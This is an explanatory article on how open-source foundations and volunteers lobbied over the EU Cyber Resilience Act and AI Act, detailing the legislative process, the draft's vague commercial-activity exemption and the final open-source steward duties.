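# How open-source communities influenced the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and AI Act, and what this shows about safety input to AI rules

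## What are open-source communities, and how can they take part in EU law-making?

Open-source software is software whose authors share the source code openly, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. An open-source community consists of the people who write and maintain such software and the organisations that support them. Between 2022 and 2024, foundations, small associations and volunteer developers from these communities won large changes to the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. In the same period, a coalition of open-source AI groups pressed for exemptions in the AI Act.

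Both campaigns mainly sought relief from legal duties, so how well these groups lobbied is a separate question from how well they represented the public's safety. The second question matters for AI policy more widely, because AI companies have far more money and staff for lobbying than any volunteer group.

### The people and organisations

Contributors propose changes to an open-source project, and maintainers, who may be paid or unpaid, look after the project and decide which changes to accept. An open-source foundation is a legal body, usually non-profit, that supports projects with staff, money, infrastructure or legal protection. Business associations represent firms that sell open-source products and services. Think tanks such as OpenForum Europe, in Brussels, publish research and bring officials and developers together. Many maintainers have no tie to any of these organisations.

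Volunteers, foundation staff and company employees all work on the programming language Python. Most contributors to CPython, the standard program for running Python code, are volunteers, according to the Python Software Foundation, the non-profit behind the language. The foundation also employs a few developers, listed on its *PSF Developers in Residence* page, and outside sponsors often fund their posts. Bloomberg funds Petr Viktorin, who reviews other people's changes and follows up on failing tests. An anonymous donor funds Serhiy Storchaka, who is often the fastest to respond when someone reports a problem. Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project, funds Seth Larson, who works on security and follows the Cyber Resilience Act as part of his job. Members of the core team can choose to declare their employers in Python's *Motivations and affiliations*.

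The Python Software Foundation's general budget comes from sponsorships, grants and donations. Its *PSF Welcomes Hudson River Trading (HRT) as a Visionary Sponsor* (2026) lists NVIDIA, Google, Meta, Bloomberg and Anthropic among its top-tier sponsors. Anthropic committed $1.5 million over two years, mostly for security (Python Software Foundation, 2026). Several of these sponsors build AI models that the AI Act regulates.

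Other projects have a different mix. The news site LWN counted 227 employers behind version 6.19 of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Intel's staff wrote 11.1% of the changes, and people with no employer wrote 3.9%. LWN could not determine the affiliation for another 9.8%. At PHP, a language for building websites, the PHP Foundation had eight volunteer board members and 11 contracted developers at the end of 2025, and its work made up roughly 42% of that year's changes to the core (The PHP Foundation, 2026). These figures are shares of changes, while the Python claim is about the number of people, so they aren't exactly comparable. Still, "volunteer community" seems to be a fair description of CPython but not of the Linux kernel.

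### What the two laws regulate

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers hardware and software that connect to a device or network, from baby monitors to operating systems. The main duties fall on manufacturers, meaning those who place a product on the EU market under their own name. They must design products securely and fix vulnerabilities for as long as they support them, normally at least five years. These duties apply only to products supplied as part of a commercial activity. Open-source software stewards, organisations that give sustained support to open-source products meant for commercial use, have lighter duties. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, and most of the other duties start on 11 December 2027.

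A manufacturer whose product meets the rules puts the CE marking on it, as seen on toys and chargers. The marking is the manufacturer's own statement that the product complies, as the European Union's *CE marking* guide explains, and no central EU body grants it. The manufacturer may assess some products alone, but for others, typically riskier ones, the law requires a notified body, an independent assessor authorised by a national government. Either way, the manufacturer bears the cost and must keep the paperwork for at least ten years. Unlike a toy company, someone who publishes code in the evenings has no staff to handle this.

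The AI Act sets stricter duties for AI systems with more dangerous uses, and separate duties for general-purpose AI models based on how capable they are (European Parliament research service, *AI Act*, 2025, updated October 2026). It bans some practices, such as social scoring, and sets requirements for high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications. A general-purpose AI model can perform many tasks and be built into many products. Its provider has extra duties if the model carries systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The law presumes this risk when training takes more than 10^25 operations. The Act exempts some openly licensed systems and models from some duties. Not every open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) qualifies. A 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules, the last of which now apply from August 2028.

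The two laws deal largely with different kinds of harm. Software security is about attackers, and the Cyber Resilience Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. AI safety concerns harm from an AI system's behaviour or use, whether or not anyone has broken in. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives the example of a hiring decision that may have unfairly disadvantaged someone, when nobody can find out why the system made it. A capable model can also help a user do serious damage while working exactly as its developers built it.

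Cybersecurity and AI safety do overlap, since an attacker who tampers with a model through a security hole creates a safety problem. Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk AI product that demonstrably meets that Act's security requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement. This doesn't count towards the AI Act's requirements on accuracy or human oversight. Experienced maintainers' skill at finding and fixing vulnerabilities therefore covers only a small part of AI safety.

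### From consultation to final text

Both laws are regulations, which apply directly in every member state, and both went through the ordinary legislative procedure. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts the proposal. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, then amend it and must agree on one text, according to the Council of the EU's *The ordinary legislative procedure*. Citizens can also ask the Commission to propose a law, but they need a million signatures, according to the Belgian Foreign Ministry's *How does EU legislation come about*.

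**Consultation and impact assessment.** Before drafting a major law, the Commission usually runs an online public consultation, typically for twelve weeks, and writes an impact assessment that compares policy options and their costs. When it presents the proposal, it must account for the scope and results of both, under a law-making clause reproduced in Law Insider's *LEGISLATIVE INSTRUMENTS Sample Clauses*. Anyone may answer the consultation questionnaire, which takes a few hours, but finding out that the consultation exists is harder. There is also no legal text yet, so a developer may not realise that a plan to secure "digital products" will apply to a free library on a code-sharing site.

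**Proposal and feedback.** After the Commission adopts its proposal, it normally takes comments from anyone for eight weeks and passes them to Parliament and Council. Commenting is free, though useful comments require someone who can read a long legal text and suggest different wording. Foundations with a policy officer or a lawyer willing to help can do that, but most projects have neither.

**Parliament and Council positions.** In Parliament, a committee does the detailed work. One member, the rapporteur, leads on the file, and "shadow" rapporteurs follow it for the other political groups. Committees meet in public in principle, and anyone can write to a member or ask for a meeting. Doing this well takes many months of staff time, preferably in Brussels, and knowledge of which members matter. In the Council, a working party of national experts goes through the technical points, and the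 member states' ambassadors handle the sensitive ones. Outsiders reach these people mostly through their national ministries. There are 27 governments, and a large company can lobby many of them at once, while a small association may manage only one or two. Outsiders can also take part through the European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body of employers, unions and other civil-society groups, which the legislators must consult on proposals in its field (EU Monitor, *Ordinary legislative procedure (COD)*).

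**Trilogue.** Negotiators for Parliament and Council then meet with the Commission in closed sessions called trilogues. *Understanding trilogue* (Del Monte, 2025) describes their working document, which has a column for each institution's position and a fourth for the compromise text, which changes as the talks go on. Parliament's rules do not provide for publishing the content of the negotiations, and the EU's General Court has criticised the lack of detailed and uniform minutes. An organisation that already knows a negotiator may learn what the compromise text says and suggest better wording by the next morning, while everyone else has to wait to see it.

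These meetings usually settle the law. Between 2019 and 2024 Parliament dealt with 415 files under the procedure, 118 of them without any trilogue. Del Monte counts 973 trilogue meetings in all, a little over three for each file that had them, which leaves few chances for late corrections. Members of Parliament can still propose amendments to the deal in the final vote, but any amendment that passes reopens the negotiation with the Council.

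EU laws agreed at first reading between July 2019 and December 2022 took 13 months on average, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly's *The EU law-making process* (2024). The Cyber Resilience Act took about 25 months from the Commission's proposal in September 2022 to signature, and the AI Act took more than three years. Influencing how a law is applied, as well as how it is worded, takes even longer. The Cyber Resilience Act will have been high on GitHub's policy agenda for nearly six years by the time it applies in full, going by the company's *What the EU's new software legislation means for developers*. GitHub is a code-hosting platform owned by Microsoft and can afford to work on a law for that long.

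### Articles and recitals

The final text consists mainly of articles, which contain the binding rules, and recitals, the numbered paragraphs before them that give reasons for the rules. The European Union's *Joint Practical Guide*, a manual for people who draft EU laws, says to keep rules out of recitals. In the 1998 *Nilsson* judgment, available from the case-law archive BAILII, the Court of Justice held that a preamble has no binding force and cannot justify departing from the articles. But where an article is unclear, courts may use recitals to establish the law's purpose, as the British explanatory notes to the *European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018* explain.

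This matters in practice to open-source developers because the 51 definitions in Article 3 of the Cyber Resilience Act do not include "commercial activity", the term that decides whether the Act covers a piece of software at all. The explanation is in recitals 15 and 18. For example, accepting donations without the intention of making a profit does not make a project commercial, and neither do regular releases by themselves. Recital 18 also excludes from the Act people who contribute code to open-source products they are not responsible for, which looks very much like the kind of rule that should not be in a recital under the drafting manual. A court would probably follow these recitals because the articles do not define the term, but campaigners should still prefer to have the protection in an article.

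### What follows adoption

Much of what developers must do in practice becomes clear only after legislators have finished. The Commission publishes guidance that explains how it reads the law but does not bind the courts. Its guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act must address how the Act applies to open-source software. Article 9 of the Act also requires the Commission to consult the open-source software community, among others, and to hold at least one consultation and information session a year. Taking part in those sessions takes preparation and sometimes travel.

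Delegated acts are binding rules that the Commission adopts under a specific power in the law, and Parliament or Council can block them. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the Commission can use them to change the lists of products that face stricter assessment, or to set up voluntary programmes for attesting to the security of open-source software. It first consults expert groups, which are panels of officials and outside specialists, and then normally posts the draft for four weeks of public comment. The Commission picks the outside members, often after an open call. Applying takes little effort, but members then have to attend meetings for years, usually without pay.

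Helping to write harmonised standards demands the most from participants. European standards organisations write these technical standards at the Commission's request, and a product that follows one is presumed to meet the corresponding parts of the law. Manufacturers can prove compliance in other ways, but following the standard is easier, so whoever writes it has a large say in what the law requires of engineers in practice. Two of the organisations, CEN and CENELEC, work through national standards bodies, and the third, ETSI, has direct members. Joining generally costs money, and the drafting takes many meetings. Even reading the finished standard can be expensive. One harmonised standard costs 300 to 1,500 euros, according to an undated page from the Canadian Trade Commissioner Service, though that figure may be old.

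Writing standards is slow even for professionals. The Commission asked for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard appeared in October 2026, according to the European Parliament briefing. The Commission had not yet asked for standards on general-purpose AI models. Instead, it points companies to a code of practice, which does not carry the same legal presumption as a standard.

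### Whose interest gets a hearing

Most of these stages are formally open to anyone, but a maintainer with a day job can perhaps follow one, while a company with a Brussels office can follow them all. The gap is widest for diffuse interests, which many people share but in which each has too little at stake to campaign alone. Secure software is an example, since nearly everyone benefits from it but hardly anyone benefits enough to spend six years on a regulation. The same is true of the safety interest, meaning the public's interest in avoiding harm from AI systems, including severe and large-scale harm.

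When only the regulated industry regularly takes part in rule-making, there is a risk of regulatory capture, in which the industry shapes the rules, or how they are applied, to benefit itself at the public's expense. Taking part is not in itself capture, and regulators often need the knowledge of companies' engineers. The test is whether the result harms the public. The same test applies when a non-profit asks for an exemption, because freeing volunteers from paperwork may do the public no harm, or it may remove a check that somebody needed.

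## Why did the first draft of the Cyber Resilience Act alarm open-source developers?

The European Commission published its draft of the Cyber Resilience Act on 15 September 2022. The draft exempted open-source software only if the software had no part in a commercial activity, a term it did not define. People who gave their code away could not tell whether they would have the same duties as a company that sells routers.

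### The duties on manufacturers

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) required manufacturers to assess a product's cybersecurity risks before release, design it to meet a list of security requirements, write technical documentation, check that everything conformed and affix the CE marking. After release, they had to deal with vulnerabilities for five years or the product's expected lifetime, whichever was shorter. They also had to notify ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, within 24 hours of learning that attackers were exploiting a vulnerability in the product. Fines could reach 15 million euros, or 2.5% of a company's worldwide turnover if that was higher.

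The draft listed some product categories as critical and divided them into two classes. Products in the riskier class always needed an outside assessment. Products in the other class needed one unless the manufacturer followed harmonised standards or an approved equivalent, none of which existed yet for this law.

Much of the software that keeps the Internet running seemed to fall into these categories. Maarten Aertsen works at NLnet Labs, a Dutch non-profit that writes software for the Internet's naming and routing systems. In *Open-source software vs. the proposed Cyber Resilience Act*, from late 2022, he found open-source projects in nearly every critical software category, including the name server BIND and the remote-login tool OpenSSH. He thought almost all of NLnet Labs' own free software would quite likely count as critical too.

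Developers who gave their software away could still count as manufacturers, because the draft's definition applied "whether for payment or free of charge". The test was whether they supplied the product in the course of a commercial activity.

### An exemption with an undefined term

In recital 10, the Commission wrote that the law should not cover open-source software "developed or supplied outside the course of a commercial activity", so as not to hamper innovation or research. This was "in particular the case" for software that is "openly shared and freely accessible, usable, modifiable and redistributable". The Commission then listed signs of commercial activity: charging for the product, "charging a price for technical support services", running a platform through which the manufacturer makes money from other services, and using personal data for most purposes other than improving the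 software's security or compatibility.

The middle part of the recital describes practically all open-source software, so a reader could easily conclude that an open licence was enough for an exemption. Michele Neylon (2022), who works at the hosting company Blacknight, at first thought the draft excluded open-source software. Neylon was replying to a warning from Aertsen in *concern re*, a thread on a mailing list for network operators. A day later, Neylon called the treatment of commercial activity "problematic". Neylon did not mind if Red Hat, a large open-source company, had to do something, but did not want a firm with a handful of staff to have to meet the same criteria.

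Aertsen looked for a definition of commercial activity in the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules. The guide defines it as "providing goods in a business related context", which a non-profit can also do. Authorities decide case by case, considering how regularly someone supplies the product, what the product is like and what the supplier intends. "Occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists" should not normally count as commercial, but it is less clear how this exemption applies to software. Aertsen asked whether MINIX, an operating system that had been free to download for 35 years and that Intel had built into its processors since 2015, was an occasional supply.

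The recital did not mention donations, sponsorship or a one-off fee for adding a feature, which are common ways to fund open-source work. The signs of commercial activity it listed were only examples, since the Commission wrote that such activity "might be characterized" by them. The draft mentioned the exemption for open-source software only in a recital, which is not binding. Aertsen pointed out in *CRA effects on OSS for the Internet*, NLnet Labs' slides for a network operators' meeting, that the Commission had also used the same phrase in its new proposal on liability for defective products.

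### Two volunteers, a foundation and a router

Suppose two volunteers maintain a library that compresses data. They accept donations, and a foundation hosts the code and downloads on its website. A company builds the library into a router that it sells in Europe.

On any reading of the draft, the company was the router's manufacturer. It had to take care that the library did not compromise the router's security, and to report any vulnerability it found in the library to the volunteers. But anyone can download the library by itself, and the draft covered components placed on the market separately, so the library might have had a manufacturer of its own.

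If donations were not commercial activity and the foundation did only charitable work, the library had no manufacturer, so the volunteers had no obligations and the router company had all of them. The Commission probably wanted this result, but the volunteers could not be sure of it, because monthly releases for ten years are hardly an occasional supply.

If donations did count, the volunteers were the manufacturers. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, read the draft this way and warned that a project would lose the exemption as soon as it accepted donations, however small. This reading went further than the recital, but nothing in the recital ruled it out. The two volunteers would then have needed a risk assessment, technical documentation and a CE marking, and one of them would have had to be reachable whenever an attack came to light. The draft did not explain how two people without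 a company should divide these duties. Authorities would have had to consider a private person's economic situation when setting a fine, so a penalty near the maximum was unlikely, but the volunteers would still have had to do the same paperwork.

The foundation could also have counted as the manufacturer. The definition included anyone who "has products with digital elements designed, developed or manufactured" and markets them under their own name or trademark. A foundation that releases the library under its own brand comes close to meeting this definition, and if it also sells support, recital 10 suggested that its activity was commercial. It would then have been responsible for code written by volunteers it does not employ and cannot instruct.

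Even if the foundation only hosted the files, it might have counted as a distributor. Before making a product available, distributors would have had to check that it carried the CE marking and that the manufacturer had supplied the required instructions. A foundation with hundreds of projects would therefore have had to work out which of them were commercial.

Article 16 also treated anyone else who substantially modified a product already on the market as a manufacturer, at least for the part they had changed. If the library counted as being on the market, an outside contributor who added a large new feature might have taken on legal duties.

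The router company could complicate things further by paying one of the volunteers to add a feature. On a strict reading, the exemption covered only software that was neither "developed" nor "supplied" commercially, and a paid feature is arguably commercial development. The final law settled several of these points, including the one about donations, but nobody outside the Commission could have known in late 2022 that it would.

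### What the early critics wanted

Detailed criticism appeared within six weeks. In *The EU’s Proposed Cyber Resilience Act Will Damage the Open Source Ecosystem*, Olaf Kolkman (2022) applied the draft to cases from his own career, such as a non-profit that publishes routing software and a hobbyist who shares firmware on GitHub. Kolkman works at the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open Internet, but he was giving his own views. He found that the articles did not clarify what the recital left vague. For example, the draft defined an "economic operator" partly as anyone who has obligations under the draft, a circular definition that he said software developers would call a bug.

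Kolkman also noticed two practical problems. Code-hosting sites such as GitHub seemed to count as distributors, so they might have had to check the legal status of whatever people uploaded. And the draft allowed unfinished software to circulate only for a limited testing period, whereas open-source projects routinely publish unfinished versions and leave them online. He warned that foreign developers might block downloads from Europe, but this was more speculative, and he gave no example of anyone planning to do so.

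Kolkman asked in one place for software under an open-source licence to be clearly outside the law, and in another for this to apply only when someone distributes the software on a not-for-profit basis. The broader request would have exempted a large company's paid product as long as its licence was open, which would have been hard to justify to that company's customers. He accepted that the law should cover products sold with open-source code inside them. Their makers would then have to test that code or help its developers get certified.

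Aertsen called the security requirements "not unreasonable", and some had originated in open-source projects. He worried about the cost of proving compliance, particularly through auditors used to dealing with businesses. Under the draft, assessors had to lower their fees for small and medium-sized companies, but many open-source projects are not legal entities of any kind. NLnet Labs had almost no staff other than developers and research engineers, but it still expected to work towards a CE marking, with money it would rather have spent on the software.

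He was also disappointed that the draft did so little for the people who maintain widely used code. Around 2,000 installations used NLnet Labs' routing security program Routinator and 1,400 networks used a related program called Krill, yet fewer than ten of them helped pay for development. A law could have made companies contribute to the components they rely on, but the draft only required them to take care when using them. A company could do that by isolating a flawed component from the rest of its product, which would protect its own customers but leave the flaw in place for everyone else.

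The most persuasive objection was about paid support. Selling support is one of the main ways for a volunteer to start working on a project full-time, but recital 10 treated it as a sign of commercial activity. A project would have become subject to the law just when it began to earn enough to maintain its code properly. The Internet Systems Consortium, the non-profit behind BIND, similarly argued in *The Cyber Resilience Act* (2023) that the draft would discourage projects from becoming more professional. Neglected software is a security risk for everyone who uses it. However, the Commission had a reason to include paid support, because some large companies give their software away and earn their money from support contracts, and exempting all paid support would have exempted them.

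### Opposing regulation or asking who is covered

Bert Hubert, a Dutch software developer who had been highly critical of the draft, later separated two complaints that people tended to mix up. One was a general feeling that governments should stay out of software, and the other was the worry that the rules would apply to "OUR software". In *EU CRA*, which discusses the final text, he observed that some organisations were so unhappy about regulation itself that they could no longer think clearly about whether it covered them. He considered the earlier worries about the meaning of commercial activity justified.

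Hubert compared regulating software to regulating food. Governments do not regulate how people cook at home, but anyone who feeds a large group must follow professional standards, even at a charity event, because food poisoning is just as bad there. The comparison is a reason not to give non-profits a blanket exemption. It is harder to apply to software, though, because a person who publishes code at home may end up with millions of users without planning to.

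Aertsen's criticism was almost entirely about who would be covered and at what cost. Kolkman doubted that certification would do much for security, but set that aside to focus on open source. The joint submission that followed in January combined the two complaints.

OpenForum Europe sent *The CRA and Open Source Software* (2023) to the Commission on 23 January, about three months before the better-known open letter of April. The think tank's five co-signatories included the Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, and the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source. The other three were business associations: CNLL from France, the OSB Alliance from Germany and their European umbrella group, APELL. The OSB Alliance alone represented around 200 companies with more than 1.7 billion euros in yearly revenue.

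OpenForum Europe wanted three changes to recital 10:

- The stated purpose should be to protect the development and distribution of open-source software. Tying the exemption to "innovation or research" invited a narrow reading.
- The exemption should move into an article, with "shall" in place of "should".
- The test should avoid the word "commercial" if possible, or at least make clear that offering technical support does not turn the publication of software into a commercial act.

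These modest requests would have answered most of the questions about the two volunteers. OpenForum Europe also put forward four broader approaches, some of which would have changed the law for everybody. One was to make compliance an optional seal of quality, which governments could require for their own purchases. Another was to start with particular product categories and consider dropping components and standalone software. Either would have released makers of proprietary software from duties as well, although the Commission had chosen its own approach because no other option covered the whole digital supply chain. A third was to move the duties from manufacturers and distributors to someone else, not yet specified.

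The remaining approach was to exempt all open-source software on the grounds that anyone can inspect the code and publish a corrected version. That is a real advantage, but it does not mean that anyone has inspected the code. Aertsen's own example of an undermaintained project was the encryption library OpenSSL in 2014, when its source code was already public.

OpenForum Europe also warned that the draft would block security fixes, especially those from outside the EU. This seems overstated, because under recital 22 an update could count as ordinary maintenance if it neither affected compliance nor changed a product's intended use. The think tank's concern about old versions was better founded. Developers need access to vulnerable releases to find out when a flaw appeared, and a duty to withdraw those releases would have made this harder.

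There were good reasons to fix the exemption, but some requests would have weakened the law well beyond what volunteers needed. An official who read only those requests might have attributed the whole submission to dislike of regulation.

### Whom the Commission had consulted

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Impact Assessment Report* (2022) describe how it consulted people before writing the draft. A public consultation ran for ten weeks from 16 March 2022, in all 24 official languages. The Commission also interviewed experts, and its contractor surveyed a small group of selected specialists and held two online workshops, with 115 and 108 participants.

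The public consultation received 167 replies according to the annexes, or 176 according to the proposal. Companies and business associations sent almost two thirds of them, while citizens sent 7.8% (about 13 replies) and non-governmental organisations 2.4% (about 4). Of the 59 companies that replied, 45 were large and only two had fewer than ten employees, although firms that small made up about 94% of software businesses in the five countries for which the Commission had full data. The Commission admitted that getting substantial input from smaller companies had been very difficult, and that it had lacked the time for a proper panel of them.

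The list of groups to consult had nine entries, from national authorities to ethical hackers. It did not include open-source foundations or volunteer maintainers, and none of the trade associations given as examples was an open-source body. This suggests that the Commission had not thought of open-source communities as a separate group that the law would affect. The annexes do not list individual respondents, so some open-source bodies may still have taken part.

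The Commission had considered open source as an industry. The annexes include a page on the open-source market, with an estimate that at least 260,000 people in the EU contributed code. They also cite a definition of commercial open source as projects "owned by a single firm" that earns direct and significant revenue from them. If recital 10 had used that definition, the two volunteers would clearly have been exempt. People in the interviews and a workshop had also told the Commission's contractor that it was hard to value commercial open-source software separately. They were talking about market statistics, but this was an early sign that it would be difficult to distinguish commercial projects from non-commercial ones.

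In *Lost in Legislation*, Stefane Fermigier (2024), a French open-source entrepreneur and co-chair of CNLL, blamed the Commission for the trouble over the law. He wrote that the law had at first seemed to cover only connected devices, and that its extension to general software caught open-source groups unprepared. By his account, nobody had properly consulted them, and the Commission's own open-source office had no part in the drafting. He added that the responsible officials did not attend a workshop on open-source sustainability in late 2022 and refused many meeting requests from open-source businesses. Officials at the 2024 FOSDEM, a large yearly gathering of open-source developers in Brussels, blamed the groups for being disorganised, which Fermigier thought unjust.

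The Commission's records partly support this, showing an open invitation but no sign of an effort to reach open-source organisations. Fermigier is less convincing on the scope of the law. In its March 2022 questionnaire, the Commission had already asked whether cybersecurity rules should apply to all standalone software, and 58% of respondents agreed that this would be effective. The extension was therefore not hidden, and an organisation that read the questionnaire would have had about six months' notice before the draft appeared. That was little help to groups with nobody assigned to read Commission questionnaires.

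The Commission tried to spare volunteers in Recital 10, so its poor consultation does not show that it wanted to regulate them. Critics of the recital mostly recognised the attempt. OpenForum Europe wrote that it appreciated the intent, and the Open Source Initiative's *What is the Cyber Resilience Act and why it's dangerous* acknowledged that the Commission had tried to frame an exception. Aertsen was glad there was an exception at all, because developers could then argue about its wording instead of defending open source from scratch.

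Fermigier and Hubert also remember the later talks differently. Hubert found EU institutions and national governments "very receptive" to the open-source community throughout. Fermigier wrote mainly about officials who would not meet representatives of open-source businesses, so both accounts may be accurate.

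## How did the open-source campaign change the Cyber Resilience Act?

By early 2023 Parliament and the Council were working on the Commission's draft, so open-source groups turned to lobbying them for the rest of 2023. The final law protects volunteers far better than the draft did. It also creates a legal category for foundations, which the groups had not asked for in their best-known letter.

### The campaign of 2023

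Twelve organisations signed the *Open Letter to the European Commission on the Cyber Resilience Act* (Harris, 2023), which appeared on the Eclipse Foundation's website on 17 April. Despite the title, they addressed it to members of Parliament and the Council's representatives. The signatories included OpenForum Europe, the Open Source Initiative, Linux Foundation Europe and several associations of open-source companies. They shared the law's aim but objected that the EU was about to regulate most of Europe's software without consulting them in any depth. They wanted legislators to recognise what is distinctive about open source, consult its community during the negotiations, allow for its many ways of working and set up a permanent channel for dialogue.

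Individual organisations made more specific proposals for rewriting the exemption. Carrez (2023), in *OpenInfra Foundation Expresses Concern over Proposed EU Cyber Resilience Act*, argued that the Commission had pictured a single company writing code in private and getting a CE marking before each release. Projects like OpenStack, the cloud software that OpenInfra supports, constantly publish unfinished work, and people from many organisations contribute to it. Carrez wanted the law to exclude "upstream" development, meaning work on the original project from which companies take their code. In January, the Open Source Initiative had similarly asked for the law to exclude everything that happens before commercial deployment, and to give no responsibility for CE markings to anyone who does not profit directly from that deployment.

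OpenForum Europe coordinated a group that met regularly to follow the legislation, and many members also travelled to meet officials, according to the Open Source Initiative's *The European regulators listened to the Open Source communities!* The campaigners included the Python Software Foundation, Mozilla, NLnet Labs and the Internet Society. Van Gulik handles public affairs for the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts several hundred open-source projects. Van Gulik's *Update on EU Software Regulation* counts "25-odd" national governments among those the campaigners talked to, along with Parliament, the Commission and Spain, which chaired the Council's meetings in the second half of 2023. No single foundation could have reached that many governments, so sharing the work probably mattered more than any of the letters.

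On 19 July, Parliament's industry committee approved a version of the law that most open-source groups disliked. In *Bad News for Open Source* (Hall, 2023), Amanda Brock, who runs the British non-profit OpenUK, complained that legislators kept offering relief to small companies but none to foundations. In the same piece, Joe Brockmeier of the database company Percona wanted a much wider rethink because he expected the rules to put startups and small businesses at a major disadvantage. Van Gulik later recalled that the committee's text demanded complex certification too early in the supply chain and set unrealistic rules for releases and contributions. The member states approved their own position the same month and drew similar criticism, according to Computing's *EU Cyber Resilience Act is a threat to open source in Europe*.

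In September a group of European open-source organisations sent another letter, this time to the Commission. According to the Eclipse Foundation (2023), which signed it, the letter argued that the law as it stood would leave smaller European companies with fewer open-source projects to use, give large corporations more control over open source and make consumers' products less secure. These arguments were about who the law would harm, which is probably easier for a politician to act on than the size and importance of open source, which the signatories had stressed in April.

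Around this time, in *Diverse Open Source uses highlight need for precision in Cyber Resilience Act*, the Open Source Initiative declined to seek an exemption for all open-source software, because this would have created a loophole for "openwashing", the practice of passing something off as open source to gain an advantage. It wanted the law to leave development in public alone, just as it left development in private alone. This request was narrower than the broadest option in the January submission to the Commission, which the Initiative had co-signed. It also made the campaign harder to dismiss as an attempt to escape regulation.

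Negotiators for Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 30 November 2023. Parliament approved the text on 12 March 2024. The European Union later published that version with every change to the Commission's proposal in bold italics. The Council approved the Act in October 2024.

Few of the participants thought they could repeat the campaign. The Open Source Initiative called the effort "not sustainable". Aertsen, the NLnet Labs employee who had criticised the draft early on, spent 17 months on the law with no previous experience of EU policy. He wrote in *What I learned in Brussels* that the community had noticed the proposal too late and had to catch up. He also thought that "we got lucky on this one".

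### What the final law says

The table compares the Commission's proposal with the European Union's final text.

| | Proposal, September 2022 | Final law, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial activity | No definition. Paid technical support is a sign of it | Still no definition in the articles. The main question for open source is whether the manufacturer monetises the product. Support that only recovers costs is not a sign |
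| Donations | Not mentioned | Not commercial without an intention to make a profit, but donations above costs can be a sign |
| Contributors | No specific protection | Outside the law if they add code to open-source products they are not responsible for |
| Package hosts | Might count as distributors | Hosting alone does not put a product on the market |
| Foundations | Might count as manufacturers | Light duties as stewards, if they meet the definition |
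| Security attestation | None | The Commission may set up voluntary programmes |
| Fines | Up to €15 million or 2.5% of turnover, with no exception for foundations | Same maximum for manufacturers, none for stewards |

Most of the questions about the two volunteers' compression library now have answers. Because they give the library away and accept donations without seeking a profit, it has no manufacturer under the Act, and the router company bears the duties. They can keep up their monthly releases, and the router company can pay one of them to add a feature, because how development is funded no longer matters. Under recital 18, a non-profit's development work is not commercial if the organisation spends everything it earns, after costs, on its non-profit aims.

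The final law also protects an outsider who contributes a large feature from being treated as the manufacturer. Under the draft, anyone who substantially modified a product could become its manufacturer. In addition to the exclusion in recital 18, Article 22 of the final law now applies this rule only if the person also makes the modified product available on the market.

The Act is less clear about what happens if one of the volunteers starts to live on the donations. Recital 15 treats donations that exceed development costs as a possible sign of commercial activity, but leaves open whether a maintainer's living expenses count as a cost. Bert Hubert, whose readers asked about this after he published *EU CRA*, did not feel qualified to answer. He suggested it would be safer for a non-profit to own the software and pay the maintainer a salary, though he wasn't entirely sure about that either.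 The law is therefore clearer for foundations than for individuals who earn a living from their projects.

Companies that sell open-source products are still manufacturers, but they gained the right to assess even "important" products themselves if they publish the technical documentation. Other manufacturers may need an outside assessor for products in this category. Benjamin Bögel, a Commission official, explained at FOSDEM in 2024 that users can check an open-source product for themselves. As with OpenSSL in 2014, this doesn't mean that anyone will, but outsiders will at least be able to read the documentation, which manufacturers of other products can keep private.

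OpenForum Europe and its co-signatories had asked for three changes to recital 10 in January 2023. They got the first, since recital 17 now gives fostering the development of open-source software as an aim in itself. They got part of the third, because the legislators exempted technical support sold at cost but kept "commercial" as the test. The second was to move the exemption into an article, but the legislators mostly left it in the recitals. Hubert defended this outcome in another post, *EU CRA*, and reminded programmers in its subtitle that judges do read recitals.

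### What a steward has to do

The steward is the law's main invention for open source. Its duties and its protection from fines are in the articles themselves:

- Article 3(14) limits the category to legal persons other than the manufacturer, so an individual maintainer cannot be a steward. The organisation must aim to give sustained support to specific open-source products "intended for commercial activities", and must ensure that they remain viable. Recital 19 gives examples of support, such as hosting the code or steering its development.
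- Article 24(1) requires a written cybersecurity policy. It has to encourage secure development and voluntary reporting of vulnerabilities, and cover how developers document and fix them.
- Article 24(2) requires a steward to cooperate with market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce product rules, when they ask for help in reducing a risk. They can also ask to see the policy.
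- Article 24(3) applies part of the manufacturers' reporting duty. A steward must report a vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, to the extent that the steward is involved in developing the product. It must also report severe incidents and inform affected users, but only if the incident hits systems that it provides for development.
- Article 52(3) puts the same authorities in charge of monitoring stewards. They can require corrective action if a steward does not comply.
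- Article 64(10)(b) frees stewards from administrative fines for any infringement of the law.

A steward is not allowed to put the CE marking on the software it supports, because it has not taken on a manufacturer's duties. The router company therefore can't use the foundation's name as proof that the library complies.

The duties look manageable for an organisation with staff. Ruohonen and Timmers (2024), in *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act*, thought most large foundations probably had a suitable policy already. They expected the reporting duty to be harder because foundations mostly help develop software rather than run it for customers, and so may have little evidence of attacks. They also noted that the law does not define terms such as "monetisation" or "regular contributions", on which both the steward category and the exemption depend.

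At first it was unclear who would count as a steward. Ruohonen and Timmers gave the Linux Foundation as the prime example, while Hubert wondered whether the organisations behind Python and the database SQLite would qualify. Recital 19 also mentions organisations that publish open-source software "in a business context", so the category is not limited to charities. According to van Gulik, the legislators had tried not to give a free pass to "open source" that a single company controls.

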